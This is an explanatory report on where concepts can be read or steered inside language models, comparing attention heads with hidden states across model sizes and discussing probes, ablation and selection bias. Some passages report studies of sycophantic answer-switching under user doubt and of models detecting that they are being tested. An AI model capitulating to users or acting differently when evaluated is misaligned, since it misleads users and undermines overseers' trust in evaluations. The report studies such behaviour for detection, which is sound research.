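# Where to Read and Steer Concepts in Language Models of Different Sizes

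## What places inside a language model can be read or edited?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. As it runs, it represents each token as a succession of vectors called activations, each a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Interpretability researchers have found that simple arithmetic on activations can often detect a concept in a text, such as whether a review is favourable, whether an answer flatters the user (sycophancy), or whether a passage leans to the political left or right. Adding a suitable vector to the activations can also push the model's output towards or away from a concept.

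Reading or editing a concept requires choosing a component of the network and a layer. Researchers mostly choose between the output of a single attention head and the hidden state, the vector that carries a token's information from one layer to the next. One hypothesis is that a few heads carry a concept in a model with few parameters, while many heads each carry a small part of it in a larger model. If so, methods that select only a few heads should become less effective as models grow.

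### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to be a convenient example. Its hidden state has 768 numbers, and each layer has twelve attention heads.

The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector that serves as the first hidden state. Each layer receives a hidden state h and passes on a new one of the same width. (Many papers call this vector the "residual stream".) Inside the layer, a normalisation step first rescales h. Each attention head then multiplies the result by three small matrices of its own to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, divides by the square root of 64, and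 turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head's output, z, is the weighted average of the value vectors. Attention is the only step in the layer that moves information between token positions.

Twelve heads give twelve vectors of 64 numbers. In Llama, Meta's family of models, the code lays the head outputs end to end and multiplies the long vector by one output matrix, W_O, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, cut W_O into one slice per head instead. The result is identical, because multiplying a long vector by a matrix is the same as multiplying each segment by its own rows and adding up. The attention update then becomes a sum over heads:

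h′ = h + z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₙWₙ

Here n is the number of heads in the layer, zₖ is the output of head k, and Wₖ is that head's slice of W_O, which in GPT-2 small has 64 rows and 768 columns. The layer's other half, the feed-forward block, takes h′, expands it to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks it back to 768 numbers and adds the outcome:

h″ = h′ + FFN(h′)

The vector h″ leaves the layer and serves as h for the next one. Both formulas leave out normalisation and small constant terms.

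Each block only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state after any layer equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea central to its glossary. In GPT-2 small, the final hidden state is a sum of 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head contributions and 12 feed-forward contributions. In Llama 3.1 70B, it is a sum of 5,201 terms. A last matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

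A 2021 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, developed this additive picture using toy models with attention but no feed-forward blocks. The additions are linear, but every later head and feed-forward block applies nonlinear functions to the running total, so doubling an edit may not double its effect on the output.

### Why a head and a hidden state are different places

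"Head output" has two meanings. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a steering method aimed at truthfulness, reads and edits zₖ, before the output matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines it as zₖWₖ, after the matrix. Below, the term always means zₖ. The choice hardly matters for reading with a linear method, since any weighted sum of the 768 numbers in zₖWₖ is also a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in zₖ. It matters more for editing, because the two vectors differ in length and a vector added after the matrix may be one that the head could never produce.

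The head-sum formula has a consequence for editing that is easy to miss. Suppose an experimenter adds a fixed vector v to z₃. Then h′ changes by vW₃ and by nothing else, and the experimenter could have made exactly that change at h′ directly. Every fixed edit to a head therefore has a twin among edits to the hidden state just after attention. The reverse does not hold. Through one head an experimenter can reach at most 64 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, and at most 128 of 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. So if steering heads beats steering the hidden state in some experiment, the explanation has to lie in which vector the experimenters chose, how large they made it and how many layers they touched. (An edit at the boundary between two layers is a slightly different thing from an edit at h′, because it comes after the first layer's feed-forward block.)

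No such equivalence holds for reading, because the sum of a layer's heads generally does not determine the separate terms. For example, one head might add a large positive amount along some direction whenever a text is favourable, while another adds the same amount with the opposite sign. Either head alone would reveal the sentiment, but their contributions would cancel in h′. It is also possible that thirty-two heads each hold a faint, noisy trace that becomes clear only in the sum. The hidden state also contains whatever earlier layers and feed-forward blocks wrote, which the current layer's heads may not have picked up.

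Zhang and colleagues also list the output of the feed-forward block, single neurons within that block, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a large set of more interpretable directions. This report focuses on heads and hidden states because the hypothesis about model size concerns those two.

### Reading a concept

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. To train one, a researcher collects labelled texts, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, runs the model on each, and records the activation x at one location, often at the text's last token. A linear probe computes the score w·x + b, with the weights w and constant b trained so that favourable texts score high and unfavourable ones low. The probe needs one weight for every number in x, which is 64 for a head in GPT-2 small and 8,192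 for a hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B. With 8,192 weights and only a thousand texts, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on texts outside the training set is informative.

The difference-of-means direction needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the texts that show the concept, averages those of the texts that do not, and subtracts:

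v = μ₊ − μ₋

This vector and the probe's weights w often point in different directions. If both groups of activations follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹v. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks directions along which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, such as the text's topic or length. A probe can therefore separate the groups better than the difference of means, but Li and colleagues leave open which is better for editing the model.

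Two common scores are accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of texts that land on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three favourable reviews score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unfavourable ones score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly, an accuracy of 83%. Eight of the nine possible pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable review are in the right order, an AUROC of 0.89. Adding 0.25 to every score lowers accuracy at the same threshold to 67% but leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC is therefore the safer measure for comparing locations or models whose activations differ in scale, and for evaluating difference-of-means directions,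 which don't come with a threshold.

A high probing score shows that a linear rule can extract the information from an activation, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to rank candidate locations, followed by an intervention to test whether the model needs them.

### Changing a concept

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. At the hidden state the edit is

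h → h + αv

where v is the direction of the concept, often a difference of means, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. The value of α means little by itself, because activations differ in size from layer to layer and from model to model. A more comparable quantity is the dose, the length of αv relative to the typical length of h. If hidden states at some layer have a length of about 50 and αv has a length of 5, the dose is 10%. The same formula applies to a head, with zₖ in place of h.

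Ablation sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and then runs the rest of the model as usual. If the behaviour under study weakens, the model relied on that component to produce it.

Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review, and copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, that activation carried information the model uses.

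A head is causal for a behaviour if it passes such a test, meaning that removing or replacing it measurably changes the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues note that the compute needed for these tests grows in proportion to the number of components. Testing each head of Llama 3.1 70B separately takes 64 times as many interventions as testing the hidden state once per layer. Researchers working on large models therefore have a practical reason to screen heads with a score that takes less compute and run the causal test only on a shortlist, though this can miss heads that affect the behaviour but have low probe accuracy.

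### How the dimensions grow

"Larger" covers several changes at once, as the dimensions of four models show.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Head width | Hidden-state width | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 64 | 768 | 144 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 64 | 2,048 | 512 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 128 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 | 5,120 |

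The GPT-2 row uses the default configuration in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, and MosaicML lists the same layers, heads and width for its 125-million-parameter version. The layers, heads and hidden-state widths of the two large Llama models come from Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The values for the 1B and 8B models come from Meta's configuration files, as reproduced in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the head width of the 70B model. Total heads are layers times heads per layer.

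In every row, the number of heads per layer times the head width equals the hidden-state width. A single head therefore holds a twelfth as many numbers as the hidden state in GPT-2 small and a sixty-fourth as many in Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models do not always have more heads per layer. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number, and the 3B model, which is between them in size, has fewer, at 24. The 8B model has twice as many heads in total as the 1B model because it has twice as many layers. Its heads are also twice as wide, so a probe on one head reads 128 numbers instead of 64.

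The heads in the table's Llama models are also less independent than the head counts suggest, because these models use grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer has eight such sets. Four heads share each set in the 1B and 8B models, and eight share each set in the 70B model. *Keyless Attention* (2026) confirms the figure for the 1B model. Heads in a group weight the tokens differently, but they average the same value vectors. In total, the 1B, 8B and 70B models have 128, 256 and 640 distinct value sets. GPT-2 small has 144, more than Llama 3.2 1B, because each of its heads has its own set.

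The models were also trained differently. According to the model card for *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta used pruning (cutting parts out of a trained network) and then distillation, in which a small model learns to match the output scores of larger ones, here Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The 1B model is therefore not independent of the other two. Similarities in where its concepts sit could come from this shared origin, and differences could come from the pruning as easily as from the size.

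### The question in two parts

Whether the best location moves as models grow is really a question about two things that can vary separately.

One question is which component to use, and whether a single head or a small set of heads works better than the whole hidden state at a given model size. A concept is concentrated if a few heads carry it and diffuse if many heads each carry a little. If concepts become more diffuse with size, as hypothesized, the best single head should fall further behind the hidden state in larger models, and ablating the top few heads should do less damage. This comparison is prone to selection bias, because the best of 5,120 heads will look better by luck alone than the best of 80 hidden states.

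The other is the layer. Layer 12 is the last layer of GPT-2 small but an early layer of Llama 3.1 70B, so comparisons across sizes use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Zhang and colleagues number a hidden state by the layer it enters, while Ferrando and colleagues number it by the layer it leaves. This one-layer difference is 6% of the depth of a 16-layer model but about 1% of an 80-layer one, so a small apparent shift in the best layer between two such models may only reflect a difference in numbering.

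The hidden state could be the best location at every model size while its best layer changes, or the best layer could stay at half depth while attention heads lose their advantage. Either pattern could also hold for how well a concept can be read but not for how much an edit changes behaviour, because a probe can succeed at a location that the model never uses for the behaviour in question.

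## Why might a concept spread out as a model grows?

A concept can be "diffuse" in at least three senses: no single head reads it well, many heads read it about equally well, or its effect on behaviour persists after the loss of any few heads. Any of these can hold without the other two, so finding one does not establish the others.

### Three meanings of "diffuse"

Suppose a model classifies short reviews as favourable or unfavourable using two heads. One records whether the adjective is positive, and the other records whether the sentence contains "not". "Good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. If the four phrases are equally common, each head alone predicts the sentiment no better than chance, and only a later feed-forward block combines their outputs. Sentiment is therefore extremely diffuse when measured by how well the best single head predicts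 it, even though it depends on just two heads and ablating either one destroys the model's ability to classify the reviews.

Suppose forty heads each read sentiment with 90% accuracy because an earlier layer has written it into the hidden state they all take as input. The reading is spread evenly, but the best head still reads sentiment very well. Only one of the forty may pass the information on to the output, in which case ablating that head removes the behaviour.

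A probe on one head might read sentiment with 93% accuracy while probes on all the others are at chance. If other heads take over when that head is ablated, the behaviour is robust even though sentiment can be read from only one head. Probing the intact model would not reveal these backup heads. Ablating heads one at a time can also mislead, because two heads that compensate for each other both look unimportant until the experimenter removes them together.

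### One strong head or thirty-six weak ones

A simple calculation shows how weak heads can add up. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a probe's scores separate texts with a concept from texts without it. It is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. If both groups have Gaussian scores with the same standard deviation and are equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, and

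accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. A head with d′ = 3 gives Φ(1.5), or 93.3%. A head with d′ = 0.5 gives Φ(0.25), or 59.9%.

Take thirty-six of the weak heads and assume that their noise is independent. Adding up their scores multiplies the gap between the averages by 36, but the standard deviation only by √36 = 6. The combined d′ is 36 × 0.5 / 6 = 3, so the accuracy is again 93.3%. Since the heads are equally good, no other weighting beats the plain sum. (A majority vote among the thirty-six gets only about 88%, because it ignores how far each score lies from its threshold.)

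A probe on all the heads therefore can't distinguish a model with one strong head from a model with thirty-six weak ones, but we can tell them apart by removing heads from the probe's input. Removing the strong head drops accuracy to 50%, while removing three of the weak heads leaves it at 92.5% and removing twelve leaves it at 89.0%.

The assumption that noise is independent across heads is doubtful. The same text normally produces the same activations, so "noise" here means differences between texts that are unrelated to the concept, such as topic or length. All heads in a layer process the same hidden states, so an unusual text will probably shift many of them together. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes a similar problem in the brain, where neurons in the cortex take their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with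 its signal. Adding more neurons can't average that noise away.

If every pair of heads has noise correlation ρ, and each of n heads has the same separation d′, the combined separation D is given by

D² = n·d′² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the thirty-six weak heads reach a D of only 1.41, and accuracy drops from 93.3% to 76.0%. Adding more such heads could never raise it above 78.5%. This limit is a special case of a formula in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, I = I₀/(1 + εI₀), where I₀ is the information available without the shared noise and ε is the strength of that noise. However large I₀ becomes, I stays below 1/ε. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports similar levelling-off in recordings of hundreds of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. By extrapolation, tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the information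 about a moving stimulus, far fewer neurons than the area contains.

Correlated noise can also make heads more accurate together. If two heads with d′ = 0.5 have scores that move in opposite directions when the concept is present, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9, subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the noise. This gives 86.8% accuracy, against 63.8% if the noise were independent. *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* found real cases in which the best linear readout did better on the original data than on data shuffled to remove the correlations. Single-head accuracies alone are therefore not enough to predict the heads' combined accuracy.

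The equal-variance assumption matters less for the argument, but if the variances differ, a single threshold may not be the best rule, and d′ alone does not determine the accuracy.

### Reasons to expect spreading

Larger models have wider hidden states, but most open-weight model families add heads as they grow and keep the width of each head fixed, as Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) note in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. For instance, the hidden state of Llama 3.1 70B is twice as wide as that of Llama 3.1 8B, but each head is 128 numbers wide in both models.

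*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) showed that a head narrower than the number of tokens it attends over cannot produce every possible pattern of attention. The paper links this limit to the performance of BERT-large, an older model with a hidden-state width of 1,024 that processed 128 tokens at a time for most of its training. Its performance fell with more than eight heads, which made each head narrower than 128. Llama's heads attend over thousands of tokens, so the limit applies to both the small and the large models.

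I don't think head width alone would make a concept spread, however.

A yes-or-no concept needs only one of the 64 or 128 dimensions in an attention head, so any pressure to spread out would have to come from competition between concepts. If a larger model represents more concepts, a head of fixed width has room for a smaller share of them, and some may end up weakly represented in many heads.

Heads can also compensate for each other. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much each head's output directly adds to the score of the correct next token. They then replaced that output with the head's output on an unrelated text. If a head's direct contribution is 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They call this self-repair and found it in many late-layer heads across several model families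 and sizes. The repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly from token to token. Informal observation suggests that it is absent for some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token.

Part of the effect comes from the model's final normalisation step rather than from backup heads. This step divides the hidden state by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the hidden state, so normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this, and treat the figure as a rough guide. They also studied one head in a 160-million-parameter model, on the tokens where it mattered most. Normalisation scaled up the remainder on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. A behaviour can therefore look robust partly because of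 the ablation method.

Genuine backup exists even in GPT-2 small. Given "After Anna and Paul left the shop, Paul handed the bag to", the model predicts "Anna" mainly through three heads that copy the name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studied what happens without those heads. Backup heads raise the name's score, and two heads that normally lower it do so less. These two heads account for 39% of the self-repair. Since a model with only 144 heads already has backup, backup supports the size hypothesis only if it gets stronger in larger models, which neither study shows.

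### Reasons to expect concentration

A model with more heads also has room for more specialized heads. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asks how many relations of the form "this token should attend to that one" a layer can store. When m items share a hidden state of width d, and m is much larger than d, their vectors overlap and the items interfere with one another. In Adler's construction, a head with key width u that handles B items has a signal proportional to u and noise proportional to (B/d)·√(u log m). To keep the noise below the signal, u must grow as (B/d)² log m.

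One head that handles all m items therefore needs a key width of order (m/d)² log m. If m/d heads handle d items each, each head needs a key width of only order log m, for a total of order (m/d) log m. Splitting saves a factor of m/d, at least within this type of construction. It spreads the model's relations over more heads, but each relation still belongs to exactly one head.

Adler tested the theory on single attention layers with up to a few thousand items. In the main experiments, the best number of heads rose roughly in line with m/d, and the best heads were only 5 to 24 numbers wide. A more realistic test used a full transformer layer with GPT-2's embeddings for 6,144 tokens, where m/d is 8, and four or eight heads usually worked best. With a total key width of 256 or more, single-head models either failed completely or stalled near 81% accuracy. These experiments concern where a head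 attends, whereas a probe reads the values that the head brings back. Adler also suggests that models may copy important relations into several heads to reduce noise, which would favour spreading.

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, compare two ways of enlarging attention. If heads become ever wider while their number stays fixed, all heads in a layer end up identical. This holds under a scaling rule that divides the query-key product by the head width, instead of by its square root as in standard transformers. If the number of heads grows at a fixed width, the heads stay different, and each behaves like an independent draw from a common distribution. Real model families mostly grow in the second way. (The draws are independent with respect to the random start of training. The heads still process the same texts, so their noise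 can be correlated.)

This picture suggests that, as models grow, a concept could become less diffuse when measured by probing but more diffuse when measured by ablation. With more draws, the best head is likely to be a more extreme specialist, so it may read the concept better. Each head also contributes a smaller share of the layer's total output, so removing one may matter less. Both results would be correct because they reflect different meanings of "diffuse". The exact theory covers a simpler training algorithm than the one developers normally use, and it assumes a fixed number of training steps. The language models in the accompanying experiments were tiny, and the base version had four layers and eight heads of width eight.

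Grouped-query attention complicates the count because heads that share keys and values are not independent. Suppose the thirty-six weak heads came from just five groups, and heads in the same group had identical scores. They would count as only five independent heads, and their combined accuracy would be 71.2% instead of 93.3%. Heads in a group actually weight the tokens differently, so accuracy should fall by less than this. Still, sharing can make a concept look evenly spread across heads when only a few sets of values carry it.

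### What experiments on head width and head count found

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, each output bit depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even, so the model mainly has to learn which bits to attend to. In the second, the model has to infer a rule from earlier states of a grid of cells and then apply it. Adding heads of a fixed width lowered the final loss on both tasks. The researchers then fixed the total width at 128 and varied the number of heads it was divided into. With 128 heads of width one, the model still learned the first task, but it learned the second much more slowly than with fewer, wider heads, probably because such narrow heads had too little room for information about the rule.

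The same researchers also studied Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They took the attention patterns of up to sixteen heads from just after a model acquired a skill and inserted them into the checkpoint just before. Inserting patterns from more heads raised the probability of the correct answer further. The skill therefore involved several heads, but this doesn't make it robust. In a repetition task, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies, so losing either would break the skill. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

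Tokui and colleagues ran the most realistic controlled comparison. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then on 8 billion tokens of long texts. Models of the same size differed only in how they divided the same attention budget into heads in the quarter of layers that attend to the whole text. The researchers scored each model out of 100 on finding and using information in texts of up to 262,144 tokens. They also counted retrieval heads, which score at least 0.1 on a measure of how well a head picks out a fact hidden in a long text.

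| Head width | Retrieval heads, 0.6B | Retrieval score, 0.6B | Retrieval score, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.0 of 96 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 8.3 of 48 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 6.3 of 24 | 41.2 | 50.9 |

Fewer, wider heads gave better retrieval at both sizes, but the evidence is not very firm. The 0.6B figures are averages over three runs whose scores varied by several points, and each 3B design had only one run. Head width made little difference on short tasks that did not require retrieval. The head totals are calculated from the reported percentages and layer layout.

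The number of retrieval heads is better evidence about spreading than the scores are. The models with the narrowest heads had four times as many heads as those with the widest, but about the same number of retrieval heads. If retrieval automatically spread over all available heads, the number of retrieval heads should have risen roughly fourfold. This is evidence against automatic spreading, though the measure tracks attention and not the effect of ablation. Retrieval is also a skill, and a concept such as sentiment may behave differently.

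Head width also affected the rest of the network. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during the long-text training, the 0.6B models with the widest heads still gained 7.35 points, while those with the narrowest gained nothing. This gain must have come through other parts of the network, such as the embeddings and feed-forward blocks. Changing the head layout can therefore change what the hidden state contains, which also affects the comparison between heads and hidden states.

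None of these experiments reproduces how real model families grow, with several dimensions increasing together. Most exchange head width for head count at a fixed model size, and the largest model has 3 billion parameters. Comparisons within trained families such as Pythia and Qwen2.5 do capture this growth, but differences between the families may reflect architecture as much as size.

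## Do attention heads or hidden states give the better probe?

The size hypothesis predicts that single heads give the better probe in a family's small models and hidden states do in its large ones. No published study appears to report this pattern. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, came closest to testing for it. They scanned every head and every layer's hidden state in eight language models and found no clear reversal. Most other studies compare the two locations in a single model, where the better one depends on the concept and the scoring method.

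### Comparisons within a single model

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied dialogues in which a model answers a factual question correctly, the user expresses doubt, and the model sometimes switches to a wrong answer. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and trained linear probes to tell whether the model had switched. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the hidden-state probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and the probe on feed-forward outputs peaked at 97.3% around layer 10. They also probed each attention head separately, and only a small subset had high accuracy, mostly in the middle layers. The contrast between heads was even sharper in Llama 3.2 3B.

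A few heads stand out from the rest, but a probe on the hidden state is already 99.6% accurate at detecting sycophancy, so no head can do better by more than 0.4 points. Genadi and colleagues prefer heads mainly because steering worked better there. The example dialogues include the model's second reply, and the sycophantic replies often open with an apology or tell the user "You are absolutely correct". A probe that reads a token after such a phrase could be near-perfect simply because it detects the phrase.

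Probes for harmful content score nearly as well at the hidden state as at the attention output. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) compared the two at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes averaged 90% at the attention output and 89% at the hidden state across many subcategories of harm. On texts from a different source, they scored 65% and 60%, so the attention output generalised somewhat better. However, the attention output combines all the heads in a layer, so these results don't show how well a probe on any single head would do.

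Hidden states give clearly better probes for properties of individual words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained probes for a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). On average across BERT and several newer models, hidden-state probes were more accurate than attention-output probes at nearly all depths. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 60–90% at the hidden state and only 20–40% at the attention output. The gap was smaller for inflection, where accuracy was between 70% and 100% at both locations.

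The way attention works can explain much of this variation. A word's identity is in its hidden state from the embedding onwards, while a head mostly brings in information about other words. But information about the user's doubt can reach a later token only through attention, so some head must carry it. A comparison across model sizes therefore has to use the same concept at every size. Otherwise, a change of concept could look like an effect of size.

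Some signals are hard to read at any single head. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained a small neural network on each of the 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat to predict the difference between an answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the probability that the model gave it. The best head explained 8.5% of the variance, and the average head 2.2%. These low scores could mean that the signal is spread across many heads, or that the target is hard to predict from anywhere in the model. Only a probe on the hidden state, with the same target, can separate these explanations.

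### How luck favours the best head

A model has many more heads than layers, so the best head has more chances to score well by luck than the best hidden state does. Suppose a researcher tests probes on 200 texts, half of which show the concept, and no location contains any information about it. Each probe gets about 100 texts right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1 texts, or 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent across n probes, the best one scores about

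50% + 3.5% × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard Gaussian. This is 3.04 for 512 draws and 3.68 for 5,120.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best useless head | 61% (of 512) | 63% (of 5,120) |
| Best useless hidden state | 56% (of 16) | 59% (of 80) |

Selection inflates the best head's score more in the larger model, but it also inflates the best hidden state's score more. If all the errors were independent, heads would gain about 4.5 points over hidden states by luck at both sizes. But hidden states in neighbouring layers are very similar, because each layer only adds to the one before, so 80 hidden states provide far fewer than 80 independent chances of a high score. At the extreme, if a model's hidden states all gave the same predictions, their best score would stay at 50%, and the heads' advantage would grow from 11 points in the 1B model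 to 13 points in the 70B model. Selection bias therefore favours heads at every size, and probably somewhat more in larger models.

This matters when reading published maxima. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a top accuracy of 90% for political leaning among the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, at head 19 of layer 30. Luck alone would not produce 90% on a test set of reasonable size, but it can add a few points and determine which head scores highest. For example, if twenty heads each had a true accuracy of 88%, the top score on 200 texts would be about 92%.

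The problem also affects comparisons of hidden states across model sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, and plotted the score of each model's best probe against the model's size. Larger models usually have more layers to choose from. The score is the distance of AUROC from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that does worse than chance by luck counts as a success. Without a correction, picking the best probe and counting both directions both raise the scores.

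One remedy is held-out selection, in which the researcher picks the best head on one set of texts and reports its accuracy on another. A useless head picked for scoring 63% on the first set will average 50% on the second. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher has to choose the hidden-state layer in the same way. Noise can still lead the researcher to pick a head that isn't really the best, and the reported accuracy is then fair for the chosen head but too low for the best one.

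The other remedy is a permutation null for the maximum. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire scan, and records the highest score at any head. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the maximum can get by luck. To count as better than luck, the real best head has to score higher than 95% of these maxima. In the example with 200 texts and independent heads, the threshold would be about 63% for 512 heads and 65% for 5,120. Shuffling only the labels preserves any correlations between heads, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how many heads are effectively independent. The test does not correct the best head's inflated score.

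Neither remedy removes a handicap that hidden states have because of their width. Suppose a concept has a true separation of d in every location, and every dimension has independent noise of the same size. A difference-of-means direction fitted on N texts, half of them with the concept, then has a separation on new texts of about

D = d² / √(d² + 4p/N)

where p is the number of dimensions. With d = 3 and 1,000 training texts, a single head scores about 93% in both Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 70B. The hidden state scores 86% in the 1B model and only 76% in the 70B model, although the concept is equally strong everywhere. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, and probes that penalise large weights suffer less, so the actual handicap should be smaller. Still, a fixed number of training texts can make hidden states look worse as models grow.

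### A head that beats the hidden state after correction

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied both remedies to study how Mistral-7B represents 169 demographic groups of six types. Each group combines two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or Democrat and aged 18–29.

Robbani first measured how differently each pair of groups answered the same questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Robbani then gave the model short descriptions of the groups and measured the cosine distance between its activations for the same pairs. The main measure for each location was the rank correlation ρ between the two sets of distances, rather than probe accuracy. A high ρ means that groups with similar opinions have similar activations at that location. Robbani computed ρ for 1,024 heads, 33 hidden states and 32 feed-forward outputs.

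Before correction, the best head beat the best hidden state in all six types. For example, ρ for religion and party was 0.60 at the best head and 0.26 at the best hidden state. With shuffled group labels, the 95th percentile of the maximum ρ over all heads was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type. The maximum with the real labels was higher than this in every type.

Heads have 128 dimensions in this model and hidden states have 4,096, so the difference in width might explain the result. As a control, Robbani made 1,024 random 128-dimensional projections of the hidden states to match the heads in number and width. Robbani then applied the same held-out selection to all three groups of candidates.

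| Attribute type | Head | Hidden state | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The projections score about the same as the full hidden states, so neither the number of heads nor their narrowness explains why heads score higher. Robbani concludes that heads give the better probe for five of the six types and treats the sixth, education and income, as undecided, with a margin of only 0.03.

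Head 16 in layer 11 beats the best hidden state in all six types, by 0.05 to 0.34. Robbani used this head for every type instead of choosing a new one each time, but had first noticed it because it kept appearing near the top. Part of its score also comes from the wording of the group descriptions, since labels such as "30–49" and "50–64" resemble each other as text. After Robbani removed what a small text-encoding model could predict from the words alone, the head's correlations were still 0.35 to 0.59 in five types. The correlation for race and religion dropped to 0.23 and was no longer significant.

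The best head also beat the best hidden state in all six types in Qwen3-8B and two models derived from it, but both scores are uncorrected maxima. In a stricter comparison for Qwen3-8B, between the held-out score for heads and the uncorrected score for hidden states, heads lead in three types, tie in one and trail in two. This comparison puts heads at a disadvantage because it corrects only their score, but it suggests that the evidence from the Qwen family is weaker than the evidence from Mistral.

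### Does adding up the heads dilute the signal?

Robbani's explanation is that the hidden state adds together the outputs of all heads and feed-forward blocks, so the other components dilute a signal that comes from only a few. Consistent with this, the best head beat the hidden state at nearly every depth, and feed-forward outputs scored more like hidden states than like heads.

Dilution can mean two things, however, and only one would hurt a probe. Suppose a head writes a concept along one direction of the hidden state, where the means of the two groups of texts are 3 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A probe along this direction is 93.3% accurate. If fifteen other components add independent noise of the same size along the same direction, the standard deviation rises to 4 and accuracy drops to 64.6%. The probe can regain accuracy only if it can estimate some of the noise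 from other directions and subtract it.

Now suppose the other components write to a thousand different directions, again with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A linear probe can give all of them zero weight and remain 93.3% accurate, but a raw distance counts every direction equally. The squared distance between two texts would be about 2,000, of which the concept contributes only 9, so the concept would barely affect the distances.

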